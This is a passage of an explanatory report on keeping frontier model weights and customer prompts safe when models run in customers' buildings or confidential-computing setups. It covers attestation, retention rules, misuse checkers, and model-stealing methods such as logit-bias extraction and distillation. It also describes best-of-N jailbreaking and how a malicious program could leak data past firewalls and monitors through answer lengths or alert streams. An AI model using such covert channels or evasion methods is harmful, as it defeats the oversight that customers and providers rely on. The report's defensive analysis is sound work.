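The public statements are fairly specific about customer data but not about the weights. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but outsiders can't see those requirements to judge them. Cornelißen found nothing on who owns the weights in an AI Factory, and no suggestion that a customer could take them when the contract ends. Since the companies are selling access through Bedrock, the bank is almost certainly paying to use the model rather than licensing a copy.

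Nitro seems to be part of the protection. According to Infobae, TechCrunch reported that Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. That makes sense because if even AWS's own administrators can't log in to a server, the bank's administrators can't either.

The bank still controls the building, so its staff could try to open a server and attach a probe. This would be harder than under key release, for practical reasons. AWS assesses the building beforehand, monitors the equipment, and would send a technician if a server disappeared for a week. It also does not sell Nitro cards or Trainium chips separately, so a thief would have trouble finding a spare machine to practise on. Researchers tested memory interposers on Intel and AMD processors in other servers, so their results don't show how well a Nitro server would resist.

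Each installation also puts another copy of the weights in another building. If the chance of losing the model at one site in a year is p, and the sites are independent, the chance of losing it at one or more of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, the risk is about 5% for ten sites and 22% for fifty. These inputs are invented, and the sites would not be independent, since they share hardware, software and an operator. A flaw in Nitro could expose all of them at once. So a provider that considers one customer's building safe enough may still want to limit the number of such buildings.

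A developer can also limit which models it sends to customers' buildings. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available in AI Factories, while access to the stronger Fable models depends on the country. That restriction could be due to export law, a shortage of suitable chips or concern about theft. Withholding a model is the only measure here that completely prevents theft of its weights from a customer's building, because the weights are never stored there.

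### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google has offered Gemini for customers' own data centres since 2025, through Google Distributed Cloud. This has a connected version and an air-gapped one, which runs without ever connecting to Google or the internet. Google, a partner company or the customer can operate the air-gapped version.

If the bank ran the installation, Google would again need to hide the weights from the operator, and a ban on logins by Google's staff would not help. Google therefore combines Intel's TDX with NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA says this protects the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data as well as Google's model.

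| | Claude in an AWS AI Factory | Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AWS | Google, a partner or the customer |
| Outside connection | Parent AWS Region | None |
| Main barrier inside the server | No login for the operator | Encrypted memory and attestation |
| Companies that must behave well | AWS | Intel, NVIDIA and whoever operates the machines |

The advantage of Google's design is that the hardware keeps the local operator out, and a chip maker with no stake in the model vouches for it. The disadvantage is that the published memory attacks apply to TDX, and a customer running the site could try one undisturbed. When Google's own staff run the site, they can watch for tampering much as AWS does.

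In November 2026 Google went further with a plan to offer Gemini on sovereign clouds, which local companies operate under their own country's law. These clouds are meant to be able to run for 12 months while cut off. Cornelißen distinguishes whether the provider can see a customer's data from whether the customer can carry on if the provider no longer wants to serve it or is no longer allowed to. An AI Factory addresses only the first concern well, while Google's plan addresses the second. If AWS ended the contract or the US government banned the export, the bank would own equipment it could not use.

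### Less work for the customer, more for the operator

A vendor-operated installation is the way to keep both the client files and a frontier model in the bank's building with the least work. The bank's programmers use the same API as in the cloud, and the bank does not need to configure GPUs for confidential mode, coordinate firmware measurements or hire people who understand attestation. The method doesn't alter the model's answers, since the arithmetic is the same. Amazon promises speeds as predictable as in an AWS Region but has published no comparison.

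The operator takes over that labour, some of which a normal cloud does not require. Technicians must travel to each site with spare parts and may need a security clearance. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* reports that when AI Factories first appeared, the consultant Larry Carvalho doubted that AWS had as many people for this work as established hardware vendors, and said that "boots on the ground" were necessary. The provider has less to do than under key release, where it may have to approve new measurements for every customer's machines. Anthropic prepares its model for AWS once, and AWS can then install it at many sites.

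The technicians add to the cost, and AWS gives prices only after a joint assessment of the site. Cornelißen considers the offer suitable for large organisations with their own data centres. A small bank would probably find it too expensive, particularly because it would be renting dedicated chips that sit idle at night.

The arrangement narrowly meets the definition of low-touch, because the provider has no standing access to the bank, although AWS does. The bank now relies on AWS to protect its files from Anthropic, which relies on AWS to protect its weights from the bank. This is an improvement if AWS is easier to trust, as it probably is for most companies, because it has a reputation to lose and no use for the bank's loan files. But the arrangement does very little for a customer that distrusts American cloud companies or a provider that fears its suppliers' employees.

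### Running without a connection

Neither AWS nor Anthropic describes an AI Factory that works offline, and Cornelißen reads Anthropic's account as implying a lasting connection to AWS services. Google's air-gapped product and its planned sovereign clouds don't need a lasting outside connection. Customers like being disconnected, but it weakens three of the provider's defences.

Updates reach an isolated site late because someone has to carry in each new model, security patch and improved misuse filter on a disk. A flaw discovered on a random day stays open for about two weeks on average if deliveries are monthly, and about six months if they are yearly. A thief who knows about the flaw can plan around the delivery date. The verifier's stored reference values also go out of date between deliveries.

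The provider also loses the ability to withdraw the key quickly, since it can no longer require fresh attestation every few hours. A cloud that must be able to keep running for 12 months after being cut off from the provider at any moment always needs at least 12 months of approval in reserve, so a provider that wanted to stop the service against the operator's will would have to wait out that year. The machine would also need a protected clock, or the operator could extend the year by setting the date back.

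A government that buys a sovereign cloud wants it to keep working even if a political rupture leads Washington to forbid Google to serve it. Google might worry most about its weights at that point, since a government that has lost its supplier has less to fear from breaking the contract and could order the local operator to help extract them. Hardware protection would then have to withstand a state with a year of undisturbed access to the machines. A cautious provider might send such sites only models whose theft it could tolerate.

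An air gap stops intruders like the one who broke into Fireworks AI with stolen credentials, because there is no network through which to enter or send a terabyte out. A thief needs an accomplice in the building, who could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive. But the provider no longer sees failed logins, unexplained restarts or a server with its case open. The local operator keeps those records and can delete them, so if the operator is the thief, the provider may not learn of the theft until a copy of its model turns up somewhere else.

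## Proving privacy to the customer without publishing the model's code

Wherever the model runs, the provider's program reads the bank's client files, and attestation cannot show that the program is harmless. Someone has to inspect it, but its code can reveal the architecture the provider wants to hide. The easiest way to avoid an inspection is for the provider to promise not to keep the bank's data.

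### What a promise to keep no data is worth

Providers usually promise customers zero data retention (ZDR). OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to other companies' servers, defines it as no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing, except for suspected child sexual abuse material. ZDR can still allow some storage. OpenAI's version keeps prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs, but encrypted parts of the KV cache may stay on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours, and ZDR doesn't cover features such as stored files and fine-tuning.

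From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services to test how they handle them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to empty AWS accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, a person or program must have read that prompt.

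Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies without the companies' knowledge. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. So the attackers were probably copying traffic where it first reached the host.

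Some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag, which tells a host to delete a prompt after processing it. These attackers copied prompts before processing, so a host could have honored the flag and still had the prompts stolen. HD Moore, who led the research, also concluded that the setting is no use once an intruder has access to the host.

In other cases, companies seem to have ignored the setting. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name fetched links from more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". A fetched link alone is weak evidence of storage, because an automated system might open it while handling the request. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within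 two minutes. That is hard to explain unless someone had kept the prompt.

The experiment could detect only thieves who used what they stole, so there may have been more than the three it found. OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-data-retention (ZDR) status of 125 endpoints (individual model services), some of them as a precaution.

Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three hosts, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, and other reports give different names. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which relays a BleepingComputer story, lists Together AI, Phala and Novita. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

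Zero data retention (ZDR) still has some value, because an intruder can't download stored samples from a host that keeps none. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notifies customers of leaked prompts from June and July, and IT之家 reports that an intruder had downloaded stored samples. Phala is more troubling for anyone who prefers a technical barrier, because it runs models only inside trusted execution environments.

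### Attested programs that leaked

With a technical barrier, the customer's software checks the attestation and then encrypts the prompt with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the protected machine. Anyone who copies traffic as it enters the host's network gets only ciphertext. The program inside the machine must still decrypt the prompt, so flaws in that program matter as much as flaws in the hardware.

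In November 2026, an attacker used such a flaw against NEAR AI, another host that offers confidential inference. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker ran code on one inference server through a bug in SGLang, an open-source serving program. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI had published its confidential service's code, but publication alone did not get the bug fixed in time.

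Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that the company's management service failed to check whether a user owned the virtual machine they were changing. In June, an attacker used this flaw to replace the start-up script on about 100 confidential virtual machines. The new script copied customers' decrypted secrets to an outside server. The hardware and the attestation chain worked throughout. Attestation could have helped only if the measurement covered the script and someone compared that measurement with an approved value before handing over the secrets.

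### Inspecting a program that must stay partly secret

The bank and the provider can combine five measures, none of which is sufficient alone.

The first is to divide the serving program into an outer layer, which the provider publishes, and a sealed inner program, which contains everything specific to the model. For each request:

1. The outer layer decrypts the prompt and passes it to the inner program.
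2. The inner program runs the model without access to the network or a disk.
3. It returns the answer to the outer layer, which encrypts it for the bank.
4. The outer layer erases the inner program's working memory.

If the inner program can send data only to the bank, the bank doesn't need to know what the program does with a client file. The outer layer can use existing software. OpenPCC, a standard announced on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, comes with open-source code for hiding prompts and users' identities. Confining the inner program is harder, because the program needs direct access to the GPUs and could attack their drivers.

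The second measure is to block all network traffic except approved outputs. Phala says limits on outgoing connections would have reduced its June leak. The bank can enforce these limits with its own firewall, which works even if the outer layer is faulty. The firewall should allow only a few fixed types of message, such as those needed for attestation, because a malicious program could hide client data in a free-form status report.

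A blocked program may still be able to send data to the provider through the length of its answers. Suppose the provider can see the length of each encrypted answer, and the inner program chooses among 16 lengths. Each answer then conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A ten-digit account number contains log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits, so nine answers can carry it. The outer layer can prevent this by padding every answer to the same length, but it would have to disguise the timing as well. If the model runs in the bank's building, the provider normally can't see the length or timing of answers.

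Next, the bank has to know that the published source is what runs. If the build is reproducible, the bank can compile the source itself and check the result against the attestation report. The provider can make the build reproducible for the outer layer alone. The sealed part then appears in the report as a hash, which the bank can recognise but which doesn't reveal the code.

An auditor whom both sides accept can examine the sealed part. The auditor reads the source under a confidentiality agreement, compiles it and signs the hash of the result, and the bank's software accepts only signed hashes. Every update needs a new signature. If the provider changes its GPU code weekly, that means 52 reviews a year, so the auditor would probably examine only the changes. Waiting for a signature might also delay urgent repairs.

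The last measure is a public log, which makes it harder for the provider to show the auditor one program and run another for a particular customer. The provider adds the hash of every version to a list from which nothing can be deleted. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would change all later ones. The bank's software refuses any machine whose measurement is missing from the log. The provider could still release a harmful version, but its hash would remain in the log. Customers need to compare their copies of the log, because a dishonest provider could otherwise keep a separate one for the bank. Miller adds that if the log also stores attestation certificates, auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

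| Measure | What it discloses about the model | Whom the bank has to trust, besides the chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Published outer layer, sealed model | How the model receives prompts and returns answers | Whoever has checked that the seal holds |
| Blocked network | Almost nothing | Whoever runs the firewall, ideally the bank |
| Reproducible build | Everything in the published source | People able to find faults in that source |
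| Agreed auditor | Everything, but only to the auditor | The auditor's skill and independence |
| Public log | Hashes and release dates | Someone who examines the logged versions |

For the bank's provider, the best combination is probably a sealed model behind the bank's own firewall and an auditor who inspects the sealed part. Publishing all the code would give the bank better evidence, but it would also disclose any new method of attention or expert selection.

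### Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

Apple has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders inspect a private AI service. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when the company extended it to Google Cloud, as Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports. Apple supplies the model and controls the software, and Google hosts the service. Google's servers combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip.

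Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish all the binaries, the compiled programs that the servers run. It also promises researchers tools and access to live servers in a research mode. A binary is much harder to read than source code, but it is the program that actually runs, so researchers don't need to reproduce the build. Binaries can reveal parts of the architecture to someone who reverse-engineers them, particularly if they include GPU code written for one model. The weights can stay in a separate encrypted file.

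A root of trust is a piece of hardware whose signature a verifier accepts without further proof. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A thief who extracted an Intel attestation key with a memory probe would also have to defeat the other vendor's chip. This works only if the verifier can confirm that both signatures come from the same server, because TEE.fail demonstrated an attack that passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report borrowed from another computer. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a second-hand server would not be listed. InfoQ (2026) describes the ledger as tracking every physical component.

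Most confidential-computing designs treat the host's operating system and hypervisor as hostile and don't inspect them. Apple includes them in the software it checks and opens to researchers, because a malicious hypervisor could exploit side channels even when it can't read memory.

Apple also prepares for bugs in the serving program. A separate process handles each request's incoming network data, the shared inference software restarts after a short time, and the attested keys are kept in another confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. An intruder like the one at NEAR AI would therefore have trouble reaching the keys and would lose access at the next restart, though they might read some requests before then.

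Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Its devices automatically check the servers and refuse software that Apple hasn't approved, but Apple also writes the software that does the checking. Users rely on outside researchers to notice if Apple approves something harmful.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

The Canadian AI company Cohere launched an encrypted version of Model Vault for businesses on 16 September 2026, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated installation of Cohere's models. The encrypted version runs that installation inside an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, at no extra charge.

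Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes connecting customers to a virtual machine that starts from a read-only disk image and runs only the programs a policy allows. Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, compares the machine's evidence with the values registered for it. The customer's software checks the result before sending any data, then encrypts the prompt with a key generated inside the machine. Cohere's load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, handles only ciphertext, so the attackers whom Dragos caught copying requests on arrival would have obtained nothing readable there.

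It is less clear how much of the program a customer can read. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the build process as reproducible and the programs inside the virtual machine as open source. Kerner, however, reports only a plan to release the full serving stack so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. A customer should find out which parts are available before relying on an audit. Some firmware from the hardware vendors and the cloud company remains closed, and attestation can confirm its version but not its behaviour.

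| | Apple on Google Cloud | Cohere's encrypted vault |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | All binaries, and live servers in research mode | Build process and programs as source code; full serving stack planned |
| Host's operating system and hypervisor | Inspected as part of the service | Treated as hostile |
| Who vouches for the machine | At least two independent vendors for sensitive components | Intel Trust Authority, using the chip makers' evidence |
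| Who checks before sending data | The user's Apple device | The customer's own software |

On an Intel server, Intel both makes the processor and verifies its attestation report. Cohere offers an optional check on the verifier, but Intel runs that too. Apple's two roots of trust protect better against one vendor's failure. Cohere's approach gives customers more control over the check, because the customer's own programmers can decide which versions to accept.

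Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once at start-up or for every request. Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy told him that every inference returns an attestation report. These reports would help a customer notice if a different machine had started answering, but they probably wouldn't reveal an intruder who exploited a bug after start-up.

Both companies mainly want to hide prompts, and they are willing to disclose more of their serving code than the bank's provider might accept. Cohere acknowledges that the vault does not hide the timing and size of requests or which model was chosen. Both services run in a cloud, which the bank's rule does not allow, but the provider could use the same checks on a server in the bank's building.

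### Why Anthropic wanted to keep prompts

If a system provably stops anyone from reading the prompts, the provider can't check them for misuse either. The 30-day retention rule that led companies to restrict their use of Fable took effect on 9 June 2026. It covers prompts and answers for all of Anthropic's most capable models, including when cloud companies offer them, though data retained through Amazon Bedrock stay in AWS. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode the zero data retention (ZDR) agreements that businesses had already negotiated.

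Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance, then 300 of them succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests treats 300 attempts as unrelated. It can also miss a stolen password, because a single request from the thief may look ordinary even though a week of them differs from the owner's habits.

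Anthropic said its staff could not read the retained text by default. A small group could review flagged conversations, and the system recorded each access in a log that reviewers could not alter. The text was deleted after 30 days unless the company had flagged it or had to keep it by law.

Many customers still objected. An adviser to companies told Forlini that they had an "almost allergic reaction". Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that regulated firms restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that a firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients and change their contracts. The Dragos findings support a further objection, that an intruder who opens a 30-day archive gets a month of prompts at once, while one who reads live traffic gets only what passes during the break-in.

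Anthropic has a strong case for looking across requests, but that doesn't require Anthropic to hold the archive. The company largely conceded this in September 2026, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of the traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

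The change is gradual. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day data retention as the default, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Eligible customers may use zero data retention for a limited time, until the new system is ready for them. During that time Anthropic gives up the long-term monitoring it had called necessary, so it presumably considers these customers low-risk.

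Even if the customer holds the logs, the code still needs to be verified. Anthropic operates the detection software, which has to read the text, so the bank would want to know what else the software does with it.

### Automated checks and what they cannot report

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the system's software examines related requests in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys. If the software raises an alert, the customer receives it in full, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was also testing private inference.

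A provider could put such a checker inside the protected boundary, next to the model. It would read the prompts in protected memory, and the outer layer would let out only the two permitted values. With eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible alerts, so each conveys at most five bits. That is too little to describe a client file, but a malicious checker could send one through a long series of alerts, so the outer layer should also limit how many alerts can leave.

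The same limit makes alerts hard to judge. If the bank's staff hold 10,000 conversations a day and the checker wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces about 300 false alarms a month. A single real case of misuse that month would be one of about 301 alerts, and the provider couldn't tell which. An alert about a request for attack software looks the same whether the request came from a criminal or from the bank's security team testing its own defences.

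The provider has to rely on the customer to explain an alert. OpenAI lets customers share relevant text if they want to appeal or help with an investigation. This should work when an employee or an outsider with a stolen password is misusing the model, because the customer also wants to stop them. It works badly when the customer is the culprit, because the customer receives the most detailed alert, learns what the checker noticed and can decline to share anything. The provider can still suspend the account if it has access to the system running the model.

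A checker also can't report a kind of misuse it has no category for, and the provider's researchers can't improve it by reading the conversations it missed. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. It may then retain text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

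In a contract, the provider can reserve the right to widen such exceptions. With an attested checker, it would need to release a new version with a different hash, which the bank could refuse to run. The bank would want to know what the new version reports, but if the provider published the detection rules, attackers could use them to evade the checker. An agreed auditor is probably the best solution, since the auditor can tell the bank what data leaves the building without revealing how the checker decides.

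## What the model's answers give away

Even if the hardware keeps everyone out of the machine's memory and an auditor has approved the software, the bank still receives the model's answers, because it pays for them. With enough answers, it could work out part of the model's last layer or train another model to imitate the provider's.

### How scores reveal the last layer

The score that a language model gives each possible next token is called a logit. The last layer calculates the list of scores z from a list of activations h:

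z = Wh

If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model's width is d, h contains d numbers and W is a grid with V rows and d columns. V is usually much larger than d. For example, a model might have 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, in which case a customer who sees all 100,000 scores can detect that they depend on only 4,096 numbers.

The following toy model has five tokens and a width of two.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Scores for prompt 1, where h = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 2, where h = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 3, where h = (5, 0) |
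|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| loan | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bank | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| rate | (−1, 3) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The customer sees the scores but not W or h. The third column of scores is twice the first minus the second, and every further column will also be a combination of the first two, however many prompts the customer sends. The grid of scores therefore has rank 2, which is the model's width.

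For a real model, the customer can find the rank with singular value decomposition, the technique SLIP uses to write a grid as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The toy scores have singular values of 14.8, 6.8 and 0, so their rank is 2. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small numbers, so the customer looks for a sharp drop in the singular values instead.

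The same scores also reveal most of W. The customer can use the first two columns as an estimate, with rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). These are the rows of W multiplied by a two-by-two grid G. The customer can't find G from the scores, because a model with the last layer WG and the activations G⁻¹h would produce exactly the same ones:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

In general, the customer recovers W up to an unknown d by d transformation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a way to narrow down that transformation. Many models rescale h just before the last layer, which places the activations on a sphere and the scores on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

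### The attack on commercial models

Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A log-probability is the token's score minus a number that is the same for every token in that answer. The API also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined these two features. In each query, they gave four tokens a bias large enough to lift them into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. If "rate" had a bias of 20 and scored 13 above the most likely token, its score without the bias was 7 below that token's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting all the scores for one prompt takes 25,000 queries.

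OpenAI gave permission to test five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) and used it to estimate the width of another version of GPT-3.5. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers can only make a model look wider.

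The last layer is a very small part of a large model. If the bank's model had a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, its last layer would have 800 million weights, or 0.08% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because of the non-linear steps in between, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The width is only a weak clue to the model's size. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have about seven billion parameters, but that a mixture-of-experts model of that width could have many more.

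### What still leaks

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of the token the model wrote and no longer accepted biases. Other researchers describe APIs that return log-probabilities for the top five or 20 tokens, so practice probably varies.

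Ellis and colleagues showed that even one log-probability per token can reveal a model's width. They sent strange prompts, such as mixtures of alphabets, to which a model might reply with almost any token. By repeating each prompt up to a million times, they collected enough log-probabilities to estimate the width from singular values. They then measured how long the model took to process long prompts. For a prompt of ℓ tokens, the time grows roughly in proportion to Lℓ²d, so someone who knows the width d can estimate the number of layers L.

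Researchers tested 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least three billion parameters, their depth and total size estimates were off by about 50%. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. That would buy only a rough estimate of what could be found exactly for $200 in 2024, so the API changes worked fairly well.

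Hiding the scores while still accepting biases works less well. A customer can learn a token's score relative to the others by raising its bias until the model writes it. Carlini and colleagues needed about four queries per score to do this. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover the absolute scores, which even a full list of log-probabilities doesn't reveal. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable numbers double at each power of two. When the software adds a bias to a score, the rounding therefore depends on the score's absolute size, and this can change which token the model writes. Under certain assumptions about the arithmetic, 52 queries are enough to recover a pair of scores exactly. In a separate test, Chen and Gong recovered a small model's whole last layer, up to the usual unknown transformation,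 using only the tokens it wrote.

A provider can't completely hide a model's size, because larger models remember more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 obscure questions. For example, a model can't work out an organisation's founding year by reasoning, and storing one of about 500 plausible years takes about nine bits. Researchers calibrate the test on open models of known size. The test needs only ordinary text, so restricting scores doesn't affect it.

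### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and it requires no access to the teacher's weights. In a 2024 Chinese project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Reuters, via NDTV).

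In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a skill a student model gains from different kinds of access to a teacher model. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its score on the GSM8K test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass this improvement on to a fresh copy of the original model.

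| What the student learned from | Student's test score | Share of the improvement copied |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's highest scores for the text of the questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| All the teacher's scores for the same text | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |

The student learned far more from the worked solutions than from the scores, probably because the solutions show each step of the reasoning. In programming, the student gained 46% of the improvement from the highest scores alone and, again, all of it from the teacher's written programs. A provider that hides its scores but sells the text is therefore withholding the less useful part.

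The experiment favoured the copier because the student was the same size as the teacher, both started from the same base model, and the skill was narrow. A bank trying to copy a trillion-parameter model into a much smaller one should expect to capture less of its ability. NDTV notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Those skills may be enough for a bank that only wants to answer questions about loans.

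After distillation, copiers can improve the student further with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Distillation increased the range of problems the student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably.

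A model trained on another model's answers often doesn't acquire that model's safety training, according to research cited in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). Someone who collects answers about programming to train a copy, for instance, has no reason to collect the original model's refusals to write attack software.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, they shared premium subscriptions among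 developers and evaded regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations". It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

AI companies had made similar complaints earlier in the year. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reports that in February Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described an attack with 100,000 queries. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign groups of such campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House claimed that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

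*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the September accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. The accused companies are not the only ones to have done it. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs for training.

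There is more dispute about how much distillation helped than about whether it happened. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

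The advisory is weak on this point because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The experiments with small models make it plausible that American outputs helped, but they don't show how much of the gap those outputs closed. To measure that, someone would have to train a large model twice, with and without the American outputs, and the accused companies are best placed to do so.

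### Why a private installation makes copying easier

A provider that runs its own API can look for suspicious use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs in the advisory, including use around the clock without normal pauses, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The provider can limit or close those accounts. If the bank runs the model in its own building and privacy protections hide its prompts, the provider can't see these signs.

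The bank may also face no query limit and no charge per token. If its server can generate 5,000 tokens a second and sits idle for 12 hours every night, the bank could use those hours to generate 216 million tokens for little more than the cost of electricity. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 500 tokens, the bank could match their total of eight billion tokens in about 37 nights.

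The provider at least knows who the customer is, and a bank has more to lose than someone with a fraudulent account. But an employee or an intruder could also use the idle server, and the bank might not notice.

### Limiting scores, text and queries

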